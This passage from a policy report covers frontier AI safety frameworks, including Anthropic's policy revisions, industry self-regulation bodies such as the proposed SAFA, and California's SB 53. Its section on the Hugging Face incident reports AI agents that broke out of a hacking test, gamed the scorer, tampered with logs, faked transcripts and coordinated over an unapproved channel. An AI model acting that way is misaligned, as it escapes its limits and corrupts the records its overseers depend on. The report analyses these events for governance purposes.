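A company can also avoid breaking its published framework by rewriting it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments or made them less specific without clearly explaining why. They argue that unless companies log their changes and give reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from weakening.

Vague wording makes commitments harder to check. If a company raises the risk it will accept from 0.1% a year to 0.5%, critics can see that it has become five times more permissive. But they can only guess how much its standard has changed if it replaces "acceptable" risk with "appropriate" risk.

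According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or dropped important pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach dangerous limits. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

### Anthropic's policy in nine versions

Anthropic's policy is the easiest to track across revisions because the company publishes old versions and keeps a change log. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the latest listed in METR's *Published company policies*. The table draws on Anthropic's change log and announcements.

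| Version | A main change | Anthropic's reason | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | Teams were rushing tests instead of improving them | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level while building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities don't fall into neat levels | Weaker, though the version also added a threshold |
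| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the main threats | Weaker |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied promise to pause, but regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals | One company can't meet the highest standards alone | Weaker on stopping, stronger on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research | Readers had found the wording unclear | About the same |
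| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand outside reviews | None in the log | Stronger |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New threshold for novel weapons | A closer match to the threat | Hard to judge |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff instead of everyone with ordinary clearance, and the public version must disclose redactions | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company | Mixed |

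Readers need to see some of these changes together to understand how far the policy moved. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so whenever a rival was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The third made weaker safeguards the default.

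In version 2.2, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It argued that most misuse of a model for known weapons would come from many people getting round the model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing it. That may well be right, but a company that changes a rule just before it takes effect should expect people to be suspicious of its reasons.

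The automated-research threshold is harder to judge. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, when the company was close to having to make that case, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and left only a much higher one. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and these cover some of the same ground.

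Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the February rewrite besides the argument about less careful rivals. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but they couldn't show that it was high either. More powerful models came out before larger laboratory studies could finish. This uncertainty made it hard to use the thresholds to persuade governments and other companies to act, and politicians had also become more interested in competitiveness. Finally, no company could meet the strictest security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, without government help.

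Anthropic also credits the old policy with leading it to build better classifiers for biological and chemical threats, and says other developers adopted similar frameworks within months.

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they reacted badly to the rewritten policy at first but came to see it more positively. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

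They still had several objections. A public promise to pause made releasing a dangerous model more embarrassing than a report admitting high risk will. Other companies could copy the weaker promises without copying the Risk Reports. Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. And it still mostly reviews its own work, because the policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances.

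The rewrite seems to be partly a result of learning and partly a retreat. Finding out that tests give ambiguous results is a good reason for a company to change how it uses them. The political climate has made a promise harder to keep, but it doesn't make the models any safer. The Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to restore the pause commitments.

### What a change log should record

Anthropic's log is much better than nothing, but it gives the least detail where readers need it most. The entry for version 3.0 calls the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to an explanation elsewhere. Williams and Freund point out that the new policy also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations without explanation.

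A useful entry would give the old and new wording, the evidence behind the change, and whatever replaces the lost protection. It would also name any model that the old rule was about to affect, since that is the fact a retreating company would most like to leave out. Finally, it would say what would make the company change its mind. An invented entry for a move from three-monthly to six-monthly tests might read:

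> From 1 March we will run full tests every six months instead of every three. In two of our last four rounds, rushed teams missed model abilities that users found within weeks. A model now in training and due in May would have needed an extra round under the old rule, and we will still run that round. Between full rounds we will run short hacking and biology tests every month. If any full round shows that a model crossed a threshold more than a month earlier, we will go back to testing every three months.

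A critic could look up the missed abilities, ask in May whether the extra round took place, and hold the company to the last sentence. In its real entry on the move to six months, Anthropic gave a plausible reason but didn't say what would show that six months was too long.

Companies could also ask an outside reviewer to classify each change to their commitments as strengthening, weakening or neutral before it takes effect. Anthropic already promises a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its procedures, and the same reviewer could classify changes with little extra work.

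### The Hugging Face incident

Incidents are the hardest test of a framework. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had anticipated something similar in its Preparedness Framework.

The framework's rules for unreleased models were weaker than that suggests. According to the passages METR quotes, a model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release but only "appropriate security controls" during development. OpenAI learns a model's level mainly by testing it, so the stricter rules for Critical models depended on a result OpenAI didn't yet have when the agents started the test.

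OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at the company and looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reposted by beSpacific.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unapproved message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out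 how the scoring worked.

Agents had faked 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, apparently more to fool the automatic scorer than to fool people. This is one of the most troubling findings for anyone checking a company's conduct, because a company that uses such transcripts to show that it followed its framework may be relying on records its own models have altered.

Readers pointed out serious limits to the investigation in the LessWrong discussion of the METR report. One commenter objected that the investigators could answer only seven agreed questions, and could not examine why the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators also had no access to the model responsible for most of the activity. There were so many transcripts that they needed AI to read them, and they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident.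 In one case, the AI's account did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively.

Another commenter went too far in arguing that the report could not count as independent because OpenAI controlled access and could remove material. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it, and OpenAI twice invited them back when their data proved inadequate. METR took no payment, although OpenAI covered computing worth about $400,000. Still, OpenAI could have refused the whole investigation, and METR will need OpenAI's permission for the next one.

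These limits matter because OpenAI reportedly ignored staff warnings before the break-in. If those reports are right, who could stop a test was at least as much of a problem as what the framework covered. An investigation focused on the agents' behaviour over one week in July couldn't settle this, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may make staff more guarded with the next investigators.

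It is hard to find a promise in the framework that OpenAI clearly broke. The closest is "appropriate security controls". An attack by 700 agents suggests that the controls were not appropriate, but OpenAI decides what the word means, so a strict checker would have to mark the promise unverifiable. A company can therefore lose control of its models without provably breaching its framework. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, and a court may take a firmer view of the promise.

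OpenAI did change its practices. It deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and barred its researchers from using it. In August, it tightened monitoring and made plans for a new framework. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence gathered up to 3 June, had urged OpenAI to assess the risks of using models inside the company before, rather than after, deploying them widely there.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to go further by logging every incident of this kind and investigating how training and the conditions of use led to the behaviour in the most serious ones. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, which would give investigators many cases to compare.

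OpenAI's new framework could require an outside investigation whenever agents leave their test environment, and let the board's safety committee choose the investigators and the questions. It could also require logs to be stored where no agent can edit them. OpenAI should also promise to keep a secure working copy of any model involved until the investigators have finished with it.

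## Judging how far developers can regulate themselves

OpenAI could make or drop all of these changes without asking anyone. A stronger arrangement would let the industry hold a company to standards the company would rather not meet. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that tries to do this by writing rules for its members and checking for breaches or punishing them. Chemical companies, nuclear power plants and stockbrokers have all tried self-regulation, with very different results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want the AI industry to try it too.

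### What developers do better, and why that isn't enough

The best argument for self-regulation is that developers know their models best. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, note that the people who can properly test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector. An industry body can pay what those people expect to earn, or borrow them from its members.

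A body that companies help design can also move quickly. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggests updating tests about every three months and retiring those that models have outgrown. The EU, by contrast, took more than nine months to write one code of practice. American companies have no general legal duty to open unreleased models to outsiders, so testers need their permission, which a company may give more readily to a body it helped design.

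Government oversight can be unstable too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, already tests frontier models. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. The Trump administration had replaced its first choice for director because he once worked for Anthropic. If the government rejects people for having worked at a leading developer, it will have trouble finding anyone who understands the models.

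The main argument against self-regulation is that developers have a conflict of interest. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but objects to letting companies that may benefit from weak oversight write them. Even Anthropic's *Third-party testing* calls tests under the company's own policy insufficient because they rely on decisions by "single, private sector actors". An industry body would replace the single company with several, but all of them would still be private and have models to sell. Karpf thinks the worst outcomes are likely when a handful of companies race for customers and investment with little to restrain them.

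Self-regulation also doesn't bind companies that never sign. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If American companies hold back a model for a month of testing and Moonshot doesn't, customers who don't want to wait can use Moonshot's model instead.

Finally, rules can keep newcomers out, even if nobody intends it. Suppose testing and audits cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion, and 40% for a start-up with sales of $50 million. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most small companies but not a start-up about to reach the frontier. Leading companies have the most reason to slow down that kind of start-up.

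### Why two companies may both cut safety

A company can sincerely want the whole industry to be careful and still cut its own safety work. Suppose two developers, Larch and Maple, each earn $10 billion a year from customers, and full safety work costs each of them $2 billion a year. A company that cuts this work saves the $2 billion and releases models sooner, which wins it $3 billion of its rival's sales if the rival stays careful. It also runs a 10% chance each year of a serious accident, which would cost each company $20 billion because customers and governments would turn against the whole industry. On average, each careless company therefore costs itself $2 billion a year and its rival the same amount.

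The table shows what each would earn in a year, on average, in billions of dollars.

| | Maple is careful | Maple cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Larch is careful** | Larch 8, Maple 8 | Larch 3, Maple 11 |
| **Larch cuts safety** | Larch 11, Maple 3 | Larch 6, Maple 6 |

If Maple is careful, Larch earns $11 billion by cutting and $8 billion by being careful. If Maple cuts, Larch earns $6 billion by cutting and $3 billion by being careful. Whatever Maple does, Larch earns $3 billion more by cutting, and Maple faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both cut and earn $6 billion each, although each would have earned $8 billion if both had been careful.

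A large enough fine changes the result. If a company that cuts safety always pays a $4 billion fine, it earns less than it would by staying careful: $7 billion instead of $8 billion against a careful rival, and $2 billion instead of $3 billion against a careless one. But if auditors catch only half of the lapses, the average fine per lapse is $2 billion, and cutting safety still pays. The fine would then have to exceed $6 billion to deter it.

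Verification lets each company promise to be careful for as long as the other is, though it doesn't change any number in the table by itself. Suppose Maple finds out after a year that Larch has been cutting, and responds by cutting too. Larch gains $3 billion in the first year and loses $2 billion in every later year, so it should have stayed careful if it expected to be in business for long. If Maple takes three years to find out, Larch gains $9 billion first, and its later losses take almost five years to cancel that gain. Those losses won't do much to deter companies that expect the race for advanced AI to be over by year eight.

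Shared damage from accidents makes companies want a joint rule but doesn't make them keep it. The table already includes this damage, and both companies still cut, because Larch can't reduce the cost of Maple's accidents by being careful itself. If an accident hurt only the company that caused it, both would earn $8 billion when both cut, the same as when both are careful, so neither would see any point in a joint rule. They would become careful without one only if an accident cost the company that caused it more than $50 billion, since a 10% chance of that loss outweighs the $5 billion a company can gain by cutting.

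Customers could also change the result. Amodei says Anthropic has tried to create a "race to the top" by getting companies to compete on safety. If Larch and Maple could no longer win sales by cutting safety, cutting it would save $2 billion and cost $2 billion on average, so even a slight customer preference for safety would make it unprofitable. This works only if customers can tell which company is more careful, and most can't.

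The table leaves out everyone except Larch and Maple. An accident that costs the two companies $40 billion could cost the public far more, so even a rule that suited both companies perfectly might allow too much risk.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared stricter laws, and in 1988 their trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to follow codes on pollution, emergency planning and plant safety. But they assessed their own compliance, and the association neither published the results nor expelled companies that fell short.

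King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. From 1987 to 1996, they followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to roughly 1,500 companies, using the toxic releases that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier to begin with, and after the programme started they improved more slowly than non-members.

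Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways unrelated to the programme. In *Does Industry Self-regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of membership from these differences by using factors that affect whether a company joins, such as regulatory pressure. Their study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of that decline.

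The evidence on accidents is more favorable to self-regulation. *Testing the Effects of Self-regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%.

A plausible explanation is that an explosion kills a company's own workers, wrecks its own plant and makes the news, while slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Membership also let companies with good safety engineers teach those without. If AI is similar, developers should be able to regulate themselves fairly well on model theft and on agents that damage the developers' own systems. They will probably do worse on widespread harms that nobody can trace to one company's model.

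### The nuclear institute after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of the year, American utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise standards at every plant. Joseph Rees called his study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because another accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power for all the utilities.

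Every utility with a nuclear plant joined the institute, which sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes engineers from other utilities, spends around two weeks watching the staff work and interviewing them, then gives the plant a confidential rating. But the chief executives of all the utilities see how the plants compare at their annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to sit among people whose businesses an accident there could destroy. The utilities' shared insurer also requires membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

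Nuclear plants became much more reliable. Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules in those years, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the institute.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute relied on the regulator. Rees describes how the institute's inspectors criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute then sent the utility's directors a scathing assessment, and the top executives soon left. The inspectors had understood the problem long before the regulator acted, but the company could ignore them until the commission closed the plant.

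### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that oversees American brokerage firms. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers, watches trading for manipulation and settles disputes. Members' fees pay for it.

Its power comes from the law. Congress provided for bodies of this kind in 1938, and a firm that wants to trade securities for the public now generally has to be a member. More than 3,000 are. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises every stage:

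1. FINRA proposes a rule, and the SEC invites public comments before approving or rejecting it.
2. FINRA's examiners inspect firms and demand records, which members must hand over.
3. If a firm breaks a rule, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it.
4. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.
5. If FINRA fails to enforce its rules, the SEC can punish FINRA.

FINRA has both verification and penalties, as the table for Larch and Maple uses those terms, and a firm can't escape them by resigning. In 2024 a federal appeals court tied FINRA even more closely to government by holding that it probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

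FINRA can still be too lenient. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors, but it didn't use the label in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, counted at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it.

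Nguyen and colleagues add that FINRA's board must have more public than industry members, but that public members can develop interests of their own over time. They compare industry-funded evaluation to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a version of FINRA for AI. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers, though competition law makes that hard without government involvement.

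Hassabis told Axios he wanted his proposed watchdog running within months (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Amodei preferred something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his idea as a government agency with the power from its first day to block a release.

The proposal won unusually broad support. Kahn lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who endorsed it. Sam Altman and Elon Musk each called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had generally opposed licensing AI, thought it was better than direct federal regulation. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering such a body under the SEC.

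The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Stan attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration, and both accounts could be right. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did more.

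The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already in talks before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

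As 李 describes the plan, SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before deployment;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- turn companies' voluntary commitments into specific standards;
- decide who is qualified to audit a model or a developer.

These are sensible choices. Auditors would check each company against detailed shared standards instead of the company's own vague framework, and companies couldn't hire unqualified auditors.

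The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up and wanted additional tests, but the group hadn't settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. It also hadn't decided who could join. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier. The organisers didn't expect to assess Meta's models or most open ones in the first round, although a model that reached the threshold later could come under the standards.

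The choice of leaders also matters for independence. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June and before that a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, about becoming chief executive. 李 names Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, as possible scientific advisers, but cautions that the organisers hadn't contacted everyone on their list. Both know the subject extremely well, but the body they would advise might certify METR as an auditor and is supposed to judge OpenAI.

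Stan's account of 28 September still described SAFA as a plan, with no enforcement powers set out. The next day six companies signed the Joint Commitment, so Zuckerberg and Huang, who had helped to stop the government-backed body, were now backing a lighter alternative. The commitment requires the six companies to appoint auditors by 31 December, when SAFA may not yet exist, let alone have decided who is qualified to be an auditor.

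### SAFA beside the three older bodies

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear institute | FINRA | SAFA as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Members of the trade association | Every utility with a nuclear plant | Firms that trade for the public, by law | Three founders, other members undecided |
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Teams of specialists and peers | FINRA's own examiners | Outside testers and auditors, perhaps SAFA too |
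| Cost of failing | Almost none | Dearer insurance and pressure from other executives | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Not set out |
| Role of government | Separate pollution laws, but no control of the programme | A regulator that can close plants | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None |
| What the public sees | Official pollution data, but not companies' compliance | Ratings stay confidential | Rules and most disciplinary decisions | Not set out |

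SAFA's founders modeled it on FINRA, but without penalties or government oversight it would be more like Responsible Care. Its main advantage over Responsible Care is that outsiders would do the checking. In the example of Larch and Maple, this gives the companies verification without a penalty, which works only if each would respond quickly to the other's lapses. A company would have to fear some consequence if its auditor found a serious fault, even if only the publication of the finding.

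SAFA could copy the insurance link without waiting for Congress. If insurers charged more for a developer that failed its audit, or large corporate customers refused to buy from it, leaving SAFA would cost money. This would work better for ordinary business losses from AI products than for catastrophes, since no insurer could cover the worst catastrophes.

### The best arguments about SAFA

Supporters can fairly say that the realistic alternative to SAFA in early 2027 is nothing, not a well-funded federal agency. Even a flawed body could agree on common tests, train auditors and collect incident reports, and a later law could build on that work. Kahn similarly thinks the FINRA model may be the best the United States can get under its current government.

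Critics reply that a temporary arrangement can easily become permanent. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met them and a precise plan for making them compulsory. Hassabis had offered an outline of such a plan. Since the government dropped out, SAFA has had nobody who could make its tests compulsory. Stan notes that Bill Gates has also said self-regulation isn't enough for AI. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more cynical, telling 李's source that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

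Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, have a more specific objection. Suppose SAFA requires developers to watch for dangerous use and to be able to switch a model off. OpenAI can comply, but a company that publishes its model's weights can't. The rule would ban open models without mentioning them, and only companies that sell closed models would have written it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wrote on his blog that the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect.

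Some evidence supports them. During July's break-in, Hugging Face had to turn to a Chinese model when the safeguards on closed American ones got in its way. But a dangerous open model is harder to deal with, because its developer can't withdraw it or repair its safeguards once people have copies, so a standard that requires more of such a model before release isn't necessarily protectionist. SAFA could answer much of the objection by setting a limit on the risk that remains after release, instead of prescribing safeguards that only closed models can have, and by giving open developers votes on the standard before it applies to them. Leaving them out of the first round avoids burdening them, but they might then join after the founders have settled the rules.

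### Where the comparisons break down

Nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies. A plant manager in Ohio lost no customers by telling one in Georgia how to prevent a pump failure, and could let another utility's engineers spend two weeks in the plant. Google would be much more reluctant to show OpenAI's engineers how it trains a model. SAFA would therefore need professional inspectors where the nuclear institute could use engineers from other utilities, and it would have to recruit them from the same small group of people the developers are trying to hire.

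A FINRA examiner can compare a firm's trades with a written rule. AI testers don't have such settled standards, so Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's testing process and continuous monitoring rather than one version of a model. They also note that brokerage inspections don't produce secrets that matter to national security. A body that examined every leading model before release would quickly hold such secrets, which would make it a prime target for spies.

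SAFA would also be very small. FINRA has about 3,000 members, so it can expel one with little effect on its income. If SAFA's three founders shared the costs equally, expelling one would cut its income by a third. SAFA would probably also lose access to that company's models when they most needed examining. Nguyen and colleagues suggest multi-year agreements covering both money and access, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. They would also keep industry money out of writing the standards, while companies would pay for shared testing equipment.

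Foreign activity is harder to regulate in AI than in nuclear power or brokerage. A reactor stays where its owner built it, and a foreign broker needs permission to serve American customers. But anyone can copy an open model from abroad, and Kahn points out that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military without selling it. Neither SAFA nor a domestic regulator could do much about that.

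The law required every large chemical plant, whether or not it was a member of Responsible Care, to report its toxic releases, and King and Lenox used those reports to show that the program wasn't reducing pollution. There is no comparable record of AI incidents. If SAFA's reporting rules produced a public one that named its founders, researchers could at least find out in ten years whether SAFA had worked.

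## Giving voluntary standards legal force

Legislators can back AI companies' voluntary standards with legal duties, like the one that made chemical plants report their toxic releases. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it. The EU lets developers use a voluntary code to show that they comply with a law. Proposals in the US Congress would assign testing to government staff or independent verifiers and let officials block a release.

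### California's Senate Bill 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill is the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law places its heaviest duties on "large" developers, which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

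A large developer's framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, decides whether safeguards are good enough for release, uses outside assessors, protects model weights, and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. It must also describe how the company incorporates official standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The Frontier Model Forum's papers therefore have a small legal role, since even a member that ignores them must describe its approach to these practices.

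| What the company writes | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed every year, with any important change and the reasons for it published within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new model | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
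| Report of a critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days, but within 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger |

A large developer breaks the law if it fails to produce one of these documents, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty, which depends on how serious the breach was and can reach $1 million per violation.

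So California mostly enforces what the company itself wrote, and vague wording remains a problem in court. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework seemed to require for a model rated High for cyberattacks. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It may have meant that, but a company that drafts an unclear promise shouldn't get to choose the interpretation that suits it. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever wrote it, and a legislature could apply the same rule to frameworks.

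The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. The other qualifying incidents are catastrophic harm and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, but it probably qualifies as deception because the agents tampered with logs during a test of hacking, not of deception, though OpenAI could dispute this.

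### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state alleges the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI may be able to rebut this.

A claim that the safeguards were inadequate is broader than a claim that OpenAI broke a promise, because the court doesn't have to accept OpenAI's own view of what counts as "appropriate security controls". It can ask what a careful developer would have done.

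Voluntary documents can be important evidence on that question. OpenAI's 2025 framework had anticipated something like the Hugging Face attack, which makes it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. If a Frontier Model Forum paper recommended a precaution and most members took it, a developer that didn't would need to explain why.

Following industry custom isn't a complete defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. AI companies therefore can't make a weak practice legally safe just by adopting it as a shared written standard.

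### Why a company might promise less

After the midterm elections in November, the law firm WilmerHale advised AI companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This is good legal advice, but it also shows that companies may make fewer commitments if the law punishes them only for breaking their own promises.

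Suppose a developer, Hazel, promises to retest its safeguards every 30 days but does so every 45. Its rival, Rowan, promises to retest "periodically" and does so every 200 days. Hazel runs about eight tests a year and could owe up to $8 million if each late test counts as a violation. Rowan owes nothing, though it tests only once or twice a year. Hazel could avoid the penalties by testing more often, but it would be much cheaper to replace "every 30 days" with "periodically".

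In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of testing three days late, which would raise the same issue today. A sensible Attorney General would ignore such a small lapse, but a cautious lawyer would still plan for possible enforcement.

Laws usually set minimum content rules to stop developers from avoiding liability by leaving commitments out of their frameworks. Senate Bill 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, so a large developer can't leave out thresholds altogether, as three of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison did. It also can't quietly delete a commitment, because it has to publish important changes and its reasons for them.

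But the law only lists the topics a framework must cover and lets each company set its own standards. A developer can set a threshold that no model will reach for years, or explain that it makes little use of outside assessors. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, which the final law does not. A company must also give a reason for weakening its framework, but the law doesn't require the reason to be a good one.

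A better rule would set a minimum standard and go easy on companies that aim higher and narrowly miss. It might read:

> A developer must retest its safeguards at least every 90 days. If its framework promises a shorter interval and it misses that interval by no more than 30 days, it must publish the delay within a week but will pay no penalty, provided that it has met the 90-day limit.

Hazel would have to admit publicly that it was late but would pay nothing, while Rowan would be in breach. A regulator would need different numbers for different commitments, and somebody would have to keep them up to date, but Hazel's lawyers would have little reason left to change the 30 days.

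### The legal effect of the EU's Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce any systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Code of Practice explains how to meet these requirements in more detail than the Act does.

A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a framework and, normally before each release, a model report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Both go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public may get only a summary, and only if one is needed to deal with the risk. California does nearly the reverse, requiring companies to publish the framework and send the state only internal-use summaries and incident reports. The European regulator therefore sees much more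 than a journalist can. It also hears of trouble sooner under the Code, because signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

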